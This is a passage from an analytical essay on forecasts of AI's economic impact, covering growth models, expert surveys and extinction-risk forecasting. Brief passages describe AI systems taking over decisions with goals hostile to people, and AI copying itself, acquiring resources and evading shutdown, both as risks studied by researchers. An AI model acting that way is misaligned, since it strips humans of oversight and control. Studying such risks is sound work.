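For the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32. If investment can add only machines, β might be 0.4, roughly the share of income that goes to capital. Then β + λ/φ is 0.72, and doubling all investment multiplies output by 2<sup>0.72</sup>, or 1.65. Each round of reinvestment yields proportionally less than the last, so the feedback fades. If investment can add AI workers too, β is close to 1, the sum is 1.32, and doubling all investment multiplies output by 2.5. The dividing line between the two cases is β = 0.68, where the sum equals 1.

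The sum determines how fast growth accelerates, as well as whether it accelerates at all. In the simplified equation that Erdil and Besiroglu use, a sum of 1.32 means that the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about nine times larger. With a sum of 1.02, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about a thousand trillion before its growth rate doubled. People living in an economy just above the threshold couldn't distinguish it from one just below. Over any period a government could plan for, the model therefore gives a smooth range of outcomes rather than two extremes, even though the threshold is a sharp boundary in the very long run.

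Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth can be explosive without any improvement in technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. They put the cost of one AI worker at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, an economy that reinvested 20% of its output, about the share Western countries have saved in the past, would grow by more than 30% a year. At $150,000 per worker, it would have to reinvest everything it produced to grow that fast. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the calculation also holds hardware prices constant, and they have been falling.

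"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". Because that estimate covers both events, it implies that the chance of explosive growth given widespread automation is at least about 50%. An earlier review by Tom Davidson gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives, so the two estimates are further apart than they appear.

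Erdil and Besiroglu caution against high confidence because their argument extends growth models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. They also complain that many objections, such as limits on land and energy, aren't quantified. The lack of numbers is a good reason not to treat these objections as decisive, but it doesn't show that the limits are far away.

### What GATE gives for partial automation

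Epoch AI, the research institute where both men worked, later built a fuller model. *GATE* (2025) combines a model of how computing power becomes AI capability, a model of how much work AI automates, and a growth model in which investment responds to expected returns and rapid change is costly. Anyone can change the inputs online.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) ran the model with its default inputs and found that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create and so invest less, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about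 as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and becomes explosive only around full automation.

The model does give intermediate results, but a reader who looked only at its end point would miss them. One of the brakes also contains an all-or-nothing assumption. It assumes that investors believe there is a 50% chance that AI can automate at most 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can automate all of them.

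There are good reasons not to take the growth rates literally. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The run also implies that the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. With the first two brakes, the best level is still 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho treat this as some evidence that the world invests too little, but they accept that the model may be missing something investors can see. To an outsider, that looks like the better explanation for such a large gap.

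One candidate is deployment, because the model has no separate stage in which a technology spreads from firm to firm. "Full automation" in the model means that AI can do every task, whether or not it is actually doing them. The model also omits the robots needed for manual work, but it leaves out general improvements in technology too, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is hard to defend putting the chance of explosive growth below 1% or above 99%.

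### What bottlenecks do to the range of outcomes

Sceptics of the explosive models often argue that bottlenecks would limit growth, because even if AI does nine tasks out of ten, output still depends on the tenth. A simple example can show how much a bottleneck restrains growth and whether it splits the outcomes into two groups.

Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks that complement each other, each with a fixed amount of labour. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is 0.5. (At zero, it can't do so at all.) If AI makes a share b of the tasks free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−b), so it doubles when b is half. This is because, with this elasticity, tasks combine like equally long stages of a journey, whose times add up. Removing half the stages halves the total time, which is equivalent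 to doubling output.

| Share of tasks made free | Output multiplied by | Extra growth a year if this takes 10 years | If it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 7% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 100 | 58% | 9.6% |

The remaining tasks limit output. Even when 90% of the work is free, output is only ten times larger. But this limit weakens rapidly as the share of free work approaches 100%, and going from 90% to 99% adds far more output than the first 90% did. Speed matters just as much. A tenfold gain is close to explosive growth if it takes ten years, and very good growth if it takes fifty.

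The example also shows that adding up savings is accurate for small changes but greatly underestimates the gains from very large ones. Multiplying the share of tasks by the proportion of cost saved would put the gains in the first three rows at 5%, 50% and 90%, but the true gains are about 5%, 100% and 900%.

If a forecaster considers every value of b from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance that output rises by more than a factor of y is 1/y. There is a 50% chance that output less than doubles, a 40% chance that it grows between twofold and tenfold, a 9% chance that it grows between tenfold and a hundredfold, and a 1% chance that it grows more than that. This distribution has a single peak at the smallest gains and a fat tail, with no second peak at large gains. The median is a doubling, but the average is infinite because the rare enormous gains outweigh everything else. Two people with this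 same forecast could seem to disagree if one reported the median and the other emphasized the average.

The forecast for output will have two peaks only if the forecaster's beliefs about b already have two. For example, a forecaster who thinks b is probably close to either 5% or 99% will expect that output will probably be either almost unchanged or about a hundred times larger. The bottleneck widens the gap already present in the forecaster's beliefs about b.

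This is only an illustration. It omits the cost of running AI, the capital and energy that free tasks would still need, new kinds of work, slow adoption and any effect on research. It also keeps workers in their old tasks. If they could move freely to the tasks that AI can't do, the gain would be fourfold instead of twofold at b = 0.5, and a hundredfold at b = 0.9. The gain also depends on the elasticity. At 0.25, making 90% of tasks free would only about double output if workers stayed in their old tasks. At roughly 0.6, the value implied by *GATE*'s default settings, it would multiply output by about 35.

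### One model with three sets of inputs

In September 2026, a research institute belonging to the AI developer Anthropic published a model that can represent both modest and very large effects. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same accounting as Acemoglu, but its inputs change from year to year. The main inputs are the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do. These correspond fairly well to capability, deployment and the gain from each use. The model then calculates how capital and labour respond, including how long displaced office workers take to find other jobs.

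| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work in the economy. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

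The effect on GDP is about twenty times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, although no main input differs by more than a factor of about three. (One input, the gain per use, is on a logarithmic scale, with values of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80.) The gap is so large because the model multiplies the inputs, which are all low in the modest scenario and all high in the extreme one. If the inputs could vary separately, the three values of each would give 27 combinations. By the model's approximate formula, 19 of these give a productivity gain between half and double that of the substantial scenario. Only one combination is as low as the modest scenario, and only one is as high as the extreme. This count doesn't show how likely each combination is, and the inputs may share a common cause, as discussed earlier.

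The model can't produce explosive growth. AI raises the research budget by making the economy richer, but new ideas don't lead to more automation, and physical work still limits research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops in 2030. Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low, so their 15.4% isn't a ceiling.

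### Extinction and abundance in the same model

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider human extinction as well as growth. They arrange the possible futures as a tree with four questions. Will AI become able to outperform people at every economically valuable task? If so, will it take over the important decisions? If it does, will its goals be compatible with human flourishing? And if they are, will it correct them when circumstances change?

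Suppose, for illustration, that each answer is a coin toss. There would be a 50% chance that such AI doesn't arrive and the future is "more of the same", and a 25% chance that it arrives without taking over, which Growiec and Prettner describe as faster growth without an explosion. Extinction or permanent loss of control would have about a 19% chance, and abundance about 6%. The two most extreme outcomes are on neighbouring branches because both require AI to take over.

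The tree therefore has a middle branch, but the calculations that follow barely use it. Growiec and Prettner assign the historical growth rate of 1.75% a year to every future without a takeover, and rates between 5% and 40% to futures with one. They leave out everything between 1.75% and 5%, including the faster growth they had just described. They argue that human decision-makers would remain a bottleneck, which growth can't outpace in the long run. But growth may take decades to reach that limit. In the example above, output can still rise a hundredfold with people in charge of the last 1% of tasks, which would take 94 years at 5% a year.

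Growiec and Prettner mainly ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in exchange for abundance, and their answer also depends heavily on one input, how welfare rises with consumption. If consumption grows by 30% a year after a takeover, people discount the future by 1% a year, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, society should accept a 69% chance of immediate extinction. If welfare instead approaches a fixed limit as consumption grows, the acceptable chance is about seven in a million. Growiec and Prettner consider this more cautious assumption realistic for individuals, and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

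### The equations or the inputs

O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the spread in published estimates to whether forecasters assume that AGI will arrive. AI researchers generally expect it, and economists, with a few exceptions, don't. The Anthropic model supports the idea that estimates depend more on inputs than on equations over much of the range. Its modest scenario raises total factor productivity by 0.7% by 2030, almost exactly what Acemoglu expects over ten years. The same equations give growth above 15% with inputs that the model's authors think nobody can yet rule out.

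Korinek co-wrote the 2023 estimate of an extra 2.8% a year mentioned earlier, published the scenarios that reach 18%, and is the lead author of a model whose modest case barely changes growth. He need not have changed his mind between them, because the results depend on different assumptions.

The equations matter more near the top of the range. Adding up savings can't produce 30% growth whatever the inputs, and neither can the Anthropic model as it stands. To forecast explosive growth, a model must include AI that can substitute for people across nearly all work and multiply through investment, with or without a contribution from research. Leaving that out rules out explosive growth before the forecaster chooses any numbers. Forecasters who disagree about including it disagree about economics, but this affects the gap between very fast and explosive growth more than the gap between negligible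 and very fast growth.

Korinek and colleagues match their "substantial" scenario to mid-range forecasts by Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and others. These include an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. AI Frontiers cites Aghion and Bunel on the explosive side because they consider AI that produces ideas.

The models' results depend heavily on their inputs, some of which can be measured. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, AI's share of all work has to reach 4% for the modest scenario, 12% for the substantial one and 30% for the extreme one. The extreme path requires that share to double about every nine or ten months, and the modest path about every two years and four months. The scenarios differ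 little before the end of 2027, so slow growth until then would be compatible with all three.

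## What surveys and forecasting panels show

Economic models take their inputs as given, so researchers have asked people how likely those inputs are. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people whose tournament forecasts have been unusually accurate) and 401 members of the American public. Ezra Karger and Otto Kuusela led the study, which appeared in March 2026.

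The economists gave very rapid AI progress an average probability of 14%, as mentioned earlier. The median was 10%, and the middle half of the group gave between 6.7% and 20%. The average therefore doesn't reflect a split between a convinced minority and a dismissive majority. If a seventh of the economists had been certain and the rest had ruled it out, the average would still have been about 14%, but the median would have been zero.

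### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days. Robots wash up as fast as people, and taxis without drivers go anywhere a human driver can.
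- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive.

The survey counted an AI ability only if its cost and reliability were comparable to a human professional's, but did not require that anyone use it. It therefore separates capability from deployment, which many scenarios and models do not.

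| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups give very similar forecasts, each assigning more than 40% to the moderate scenario and less than 20% to rapid progress. The format may have contributed to this similarity, since the options offered can shape the probabilities people give. Before answering, respondents also saw that an earlier panel had on average given the three scenarios 30%, 48% and 22%. The economists gave the moderate scenario 47.4%, very close to the 48% they had just read.

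Economists disagreed most about slow progress. A quarter of them gave it less than 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and North Americans. That lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. Experts willing to spend that long on questions about AI may also differ in outlook from those who aren't, which weighting can't correct.

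### Growth forecasts

Each respondent gave three forecasts for American economic growth: a median, a value they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a value they thought it had a 90% chance of falling below. They did this once for the future they expected and once assuming rapid AI progress. The table shows the median answer in each group, with the 10% and 90% values in brackets.

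| Annual growth | 2025–29, as expected | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, as expected | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 3.0% (1.0–5.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

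The American economy grew by about 2.4% a year in the five years before the survey, so the forecasts made without assuming rapid progress are close to the recent trend. Even the economists' 3.5% has a precedent, because growth averaged just over 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts' 5.3% would be more unusual, but no group's median is close to explosive growth.

The growth forecasts under rapid progress are surprisingly low given what that scenario describes. The median economist expects growth only 1.5 percentage points higher than in the slow scenario, for which the median was 2.0%. Yet by the late 2040s, AI that surpasses people at most tasks would have existed for nearly two decades, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's models, AI that can do nearly all work can make growth accelerate.

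Many economists explained their forecasts to the Forecasting Research Institute by pointing to the decades that passed between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the resulting gains in productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and the years needed to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has. These are good reasons to expect modest growth up to 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when builders would have had twenty years to build power plants with the help of very capable robots.

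The economists forecast partial use of AI, even under rapid progress. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35% of American work hours in 2024. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 10.1%, or 24.2% under rapid progress. For 2050, the figures were 40% and 62%. Superforecasters expected only 33% in 2050 even if progress was rapid. An assisted hour may involve a little help or a lot, so these figures don't show how much work AI would do. These respondents expect partial deployment to last for decades, whereas CFG's scenarios mostly placed it in the 2020s.

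The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios also gives a rough estimate of how much growth economists attribute to better AI. The gap is 1.3 percentage points a year in the late 2020s and 1.5 in the late 2040s, both close to 1.7, the midpoint of the published forecasts on a logarithmic scale.

### What the quantiles can't show

Three quantiles can't show whether someone's beliefs have two peaks. Suppose two economists both answer 1%, 3.5% and 7%, leaving a 10% chance of growth above 7%. If growth does exceed 7%, one expects it to be about 8% and the other expects 30%. If they otherwise agree, the second economist's mean forecast is 2.2 percentage points higher, and their distribution has a small separate peak at explosive growth.

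The researchers fitted a bell curve to each respondent's answers before combining them, which gave every forecast one peak and thin tails regardless of what the person believed. They also treated growth above 10% as 10%, so that a few very high forecasts wouldn't dominate the results. Some AI experts had forecast growth well above that cap. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, about 5% of the economists' pooled distribution and 10% of the AI experts' lies above 10% growth. The published distribution doesn't show whether that probability belongs at 11% growth or 40%.

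Other features of the survey may have pulled answers towards the trend. The forecast entry page prominently displayed past growth, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too much. The survey also asked experts who forecast growth above 30% or below −2% to check their answers, though they could keep them. Together, the survey's checks changed the medians only slightly, so they can't explain why the forecasts are so moderate.

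The survey is also poorly suited to detecting fears of extinction. Respondents were to enter −100% for growth if human economic activity ceased. But someone who was seriously worried about extinction, and put the chance of it at 5%, would still give an ordinary number for the 10% quantile, because extinction would lie entirely below it. Their forecast could be growth of 2.5%, with a range from 1% to 4%.

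### A possible second group of forecasters

The forecasts for work show more sign of clustering than those for growth. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults outside institutions and the armed forces were working or looking for work. The median economist expects that share to fall to 58.3% in 2050, or to 55% if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes roughly half of the fall to 55% to AI, which would mean about 10 million lost jobs.

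The researchers also divided respondents by whether they expected growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 under rapid progress. Ten superforecasters who expected such growth gave a median participation rate of 30% in 2050, with the middle half between 25% and 36%. For 22 who expected slower growth, the median was 59%, with the middle half between 54% and 61%. The economists' medians were closer together, at 46.6% and 58% respectively.

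The superforecasters seem to hold two views of the same future. In one, AI does most of the work and most adults leave the labour force. In the other, participation falls by a few points over 25 years, and an ageing population alone could cause much of that fall. The overall median of 54.6% doesn't represent either view well.

Ten people are too few to establish that superforecasters in general fall into two groups. Several respondents could also fall between 36% and 54%, since the published figures describe only the middle half of each group. Still, the researchers divided people by their growth forecasts for 2030, so the method did not force the wide gap between the groups' participation forecasts for 2050.

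### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

Tom Cunningham argued in his review of AI growth forecasts that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts and reached the opposite conclusion.

Imagine choosing a growth rate for 2025–29 in three steps. First choose a scenario, using the economists' probabilities, then choose an economist, and finally draw a growth rate from that economist's distribution. (The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this purpose.) The result varies for the following reasons:

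| Source of variation in growth, 2025–29 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The economists' disagreement about the economy accounts for far more of the variance than their disagreement about AI, but both are small compared with the uncertainty each economist expressed. The economists are more like ten forecasters who all give even odds than ten who are each certain but disagree about which of two outcomes will happen, although their uncertainty is mostly about moderate growth rates.

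However, the 0.3% is low partly because these economists expect faster AI progress to add little to growth. The shares imply that average growth in the rapid scenario is about one percentage point higher than average growth across the other two. With such a small gap, economists could disagree completely about AI progress and still give similar growth forecasts. If they had expected rapid progress to add 20 points, the same disagreement about its likelihood would have contributed several times as much to the variation in growth forecasts as disagreement within scenarios.

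The paper gives a worked example with two imaginary forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. The difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the total variance in this example, compared with 5% among the real economists.

Cunningham was explaining why published forecasts range from almost nothing to explosive growth, and some of those forecasts come from people who think very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. The survey includes few economists who hold that view, so it can't show that their disagreement with Acemoglu is about economics. But it is evidence against the claim that economists would accept explosive growth if they believed AI would become that capable. When asked to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks, the median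 economist raised their forecast for 2030 by less than one point.

Some of this might be due to how respondents understood the rapid scenario. It has no upper limit, so they may have imagined anything from AI slightly better than people to AI vastly better. The researchers found that respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. That could greatly reduce the effect on growth, because manual work would remain a bottleneck.

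### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, and AI industry and policy experts every month for three years. In February 2026, the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. The panel answered later on average, but its members are also different people, so the higher figure may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

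The panel's computer scientists expected faster growth than its economists. Under rapid AI progress, their median forecast for annual economic growth in 2025–29 was 5%, compared with the economists' 3%. For the late 2040s, the panel's AI experts gave a median of 6%, and a quarter of them gave at least 11.1%. Growth of 11% a year would double the economy in under seven years, but it is well short of explosive, so these experts' forecasts fall between those of the economists and those of the most dramatic models.

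The panel also compared AI's likely effect on society by 2040 with the effects of earlier technologies. The median expert expected a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity or the car. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the industrial revolution, which leaves about two thirds of the probability on smaller effects. The median forecast is at the level of impact that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought discussions of AI had neglected.

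This is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that experts see only two possible futures. It is also compatible with the modest growth forecasts, because electricity changed daily life enormously without pushing American growth far outside its usual range. But the comparison with electricity is vague, because two experts could both choose it while one is thinking of street lighting and the other of the assembly line.

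### Good and bad outcomes

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes are extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The researchers' answers are forecasts conditional on such AI existing.

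In the 2016 edition, the median researcher gave substantial probability to both extreme and moderate outcomes: 20% to extremely good, 25% to on balance good, 10% to on balance bad and 5% to extremely bad.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists therefore hides the fact that many of them take both extremes seriously.

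Their answers about extinction also depended on how the question was worded. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Others were asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The survey can therefore support the claim that many researchers think the risk is more than negligible, but not a fine distinction between 5% and 10%.

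### Persuasion and its limits

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction would converge if they argued with one another. Over several months in 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their estimates (Karger, Rosenberg et al., *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023).

They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The medians for AI by 2100 were:

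| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Both medians were low but neither was zero, so a policymaker told only that the groups were far apart could wrongly conclude that one expected extinction and the other ruled it out.

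In 2023, some of the same researchers brought together eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven concerned about it, and paid them to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. The two medians were hardly closer than at the start.

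Both sides put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2100 at about 90%. They also disagreed much less about the very long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI that included large falls in population or wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast powerful AI would cause harm. Sceptics generally expected the world to change more slowly and people to have more time to respond, which is similar to the economists' argument about diffusion.

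The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. The most useful was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap, which suggests that a few more years of AI progress may not settle the matter.

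The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the distance between the groups doesn't indicate how common either view is. The study shows that people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still hold opposed estimates after long and careful discussion.

### How one median moved 750,000-fold

In follow-up work to the Persuasion Tournament, researchers asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and one in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events. People sometimes cite this 750,000-fold difference as evidence that estimates of extinction risk are meaningless.

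The comparison changed both the answer format and the information people saw, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The examples could have helped respondents express a belief they already had, or suggested that a tiny number was the right sort of answer. Asking for percentages can instead push answers too high. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it feels like the smallest ordinary answer, even if they would never have chosen odds of one in a hundred.

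The factor of 750,000 does not necessarily apply to every estimate of AI risk, because the experiment asked members of the public about the total risk of extinction, and superforecasters have practice with small probabilities. The result is still a serious reason to distrust averages of the public's estimates. The public would appear worried about extinction in a poll that asked only for percentages, but would appear to almost dismiss it in a poll that used the other format.

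### When two peaks depend on the scale

Polls about AI catastrophe sometimes show many answers near 0%, many near 100% and fewer in between. One interpretation is that people have split into camps. Critics reply that the two peaks may disappear if the chart uses log-odds instead of probabilities.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of one to one, and 1% is odds of one to 99. A log-odds scale gives every tenfold change in odds the same width, so the step from one in a million to one in 100,000 is about as wide as the step from 1% to 9%. On an ordinary probability chart, the first step would be too small to see.

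The same poll answers can peak at both ends of the ordinary percentage scale but form a single peak in the middle when grouped by odds. Suppose the answers follow a common U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half. About 20% of the answers are below 10% and only 6% are between 40% and 50%, with the upper half a mirror image. Grouped by odds, 31% of the answers lie between one to ten and even odds, 13% between one to 100 and one to ten, and 4% between one to 1,000 and one to 100.

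A beta distribution with positive parameters a and b always has a single peak on the log-odds scale, at a probability of a/(a+b), however many answers pile up near 0% and 100% on the ordinary scale. The log-odds scale spreads out the answers near those ends, which lowers the peaks there.

Log-odds are the better scale for measuring how much evidence separates people's forecasts. Evidence that is seven times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not multiplies everyone's odds by seven. It moves one person from 1% to about 7% and another from 50% to 87.5%, which is the same distance in log-odds. Probabilities are the better scale for many decisions, because expected deaths are proportional to probability. Reducing a risk from 50% to 40% prevents far more expected harm than reducing it from 1% to 0.1%, although the second change is larger in log-odds.

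The choice of scale can also make forecasts look divided. The medians of 0.12% and 20% in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* both lie in the bottom fifth of a probability chart, but they would be far apart on a log-odds chart because their odds differ by a factor of about 200.

A range with no answers is better evidence of separate camps than two peaks are. If nobody answers between 5% and 60%, that gap remains on both a percentage scale and a log-odds scale, because changing the scale moves the answers without changing their order. Poll results also need careful handling near 0% and 100%. Many people round to 1%, 5% or 50%, and answers of exactly 0% or 100% can't be plotted on a log-odds scale. Whoever draws the chart has to substitute another value, such as 0.1% or 0.001% for 0%, and that choice can create or remove a peak.

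### Whether the value of the future is close to binary

Some philosophers argue that the value of the long-run future is likely to be either very high or close to nothing, even if forecasts of AI's economic effects are moderate. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) proposed a rule of thumb: maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule works best if the futures that avoid catastrophe differ little in value compared with the gap between them and catastrophe.

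Futures in which civilisation survives might be similar in value for two main reasons. A surviving civilisation that can still correct its mistakes may have millions of years to do so, and could end up close to the best future available wherever it started. Alternatively, welfare may approach a limit, so that the difference between comfort and vast abundance matters little. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation, almost no extinction risk was worth accepting for the sake of abundance when welfare had such a limit.

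MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that survival alone may not bring most of the available value. A peaceful and rich society could still lose most of what it might have achieved by making one serious moral error, for example about which beings can suffer. They suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of several factors, so that a very low score on any one of them makes the whole product low.

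Multiplying factors together doesn't by itself make the future's value binary. Suppose that value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from zero to one. The future then has about a 92% chance of reaching less than a tenth of its potential value and less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching over half. Most of the probability is near the bottom, with no second peak at the top. A second peak would require the factors to rise and fall together, perhaps because a civilisation wise enough to get one right would tend to get the others right too. The same question about common causes arose for capability, deployment and economic gain.

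Intermediate outcomes are also possible. If groups with different values divided the future's resources, and one group with the right values controlled 30%, the future might achieve about 30% of its potential. Bargains between the groups could raise that figure. People who hold the binary view have to explain why one set of values would control nearly everything, or why the other groups would use the remaining 70% almost as well.

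Answers to AI Impacts' five-outcome question don't show which of these views is right, because the question doesn't measure how much better "extremely good" is than "on balance good". Two people could give the same percentages even if one thinks it is twice as good and the other thinks it is a million times as good. Forecasts of moderate growth aren't evidence against the binary view either. An economist can expect growth of 2.5% a year for the next 25 years and still believe that nearly everything of value depends on whether humanity survives the century.

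## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

The public's two median estimates of extinction risk differ 750,000-fold, which suggests how much an answer can depend on the question. Psychologists have run experiments on such effects since the 1970s. Only some of the errors they found push estimates towards the extremes, and those could help explain extreme estimates of AI's impact. Others push estimates towards the middle or towards whichever outcome the question describes most fully.

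### When a story seems likelier than its ending

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge otherwise, and called this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, and 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Adding feminism makes the statement fit Linda's description better, even though it also makes it less likely to be true.

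Tversky and Kahneman tested whether students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "believable". When students rated each statement separately, 82% made the error. That fell to 57% when the simpler statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, so misreading may account for part of the effect. In another experiment, students bet on sequences of coloured die rolls without any mention of probability. One sequence was the same as another with an extra roll at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Of those playing for real money, 65% still chose the longer one, which had a more typical mix of colours.

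The test closest to an AI scenario involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and over three times as high, 0.47%, for both events, although the second outcome required an additional event.

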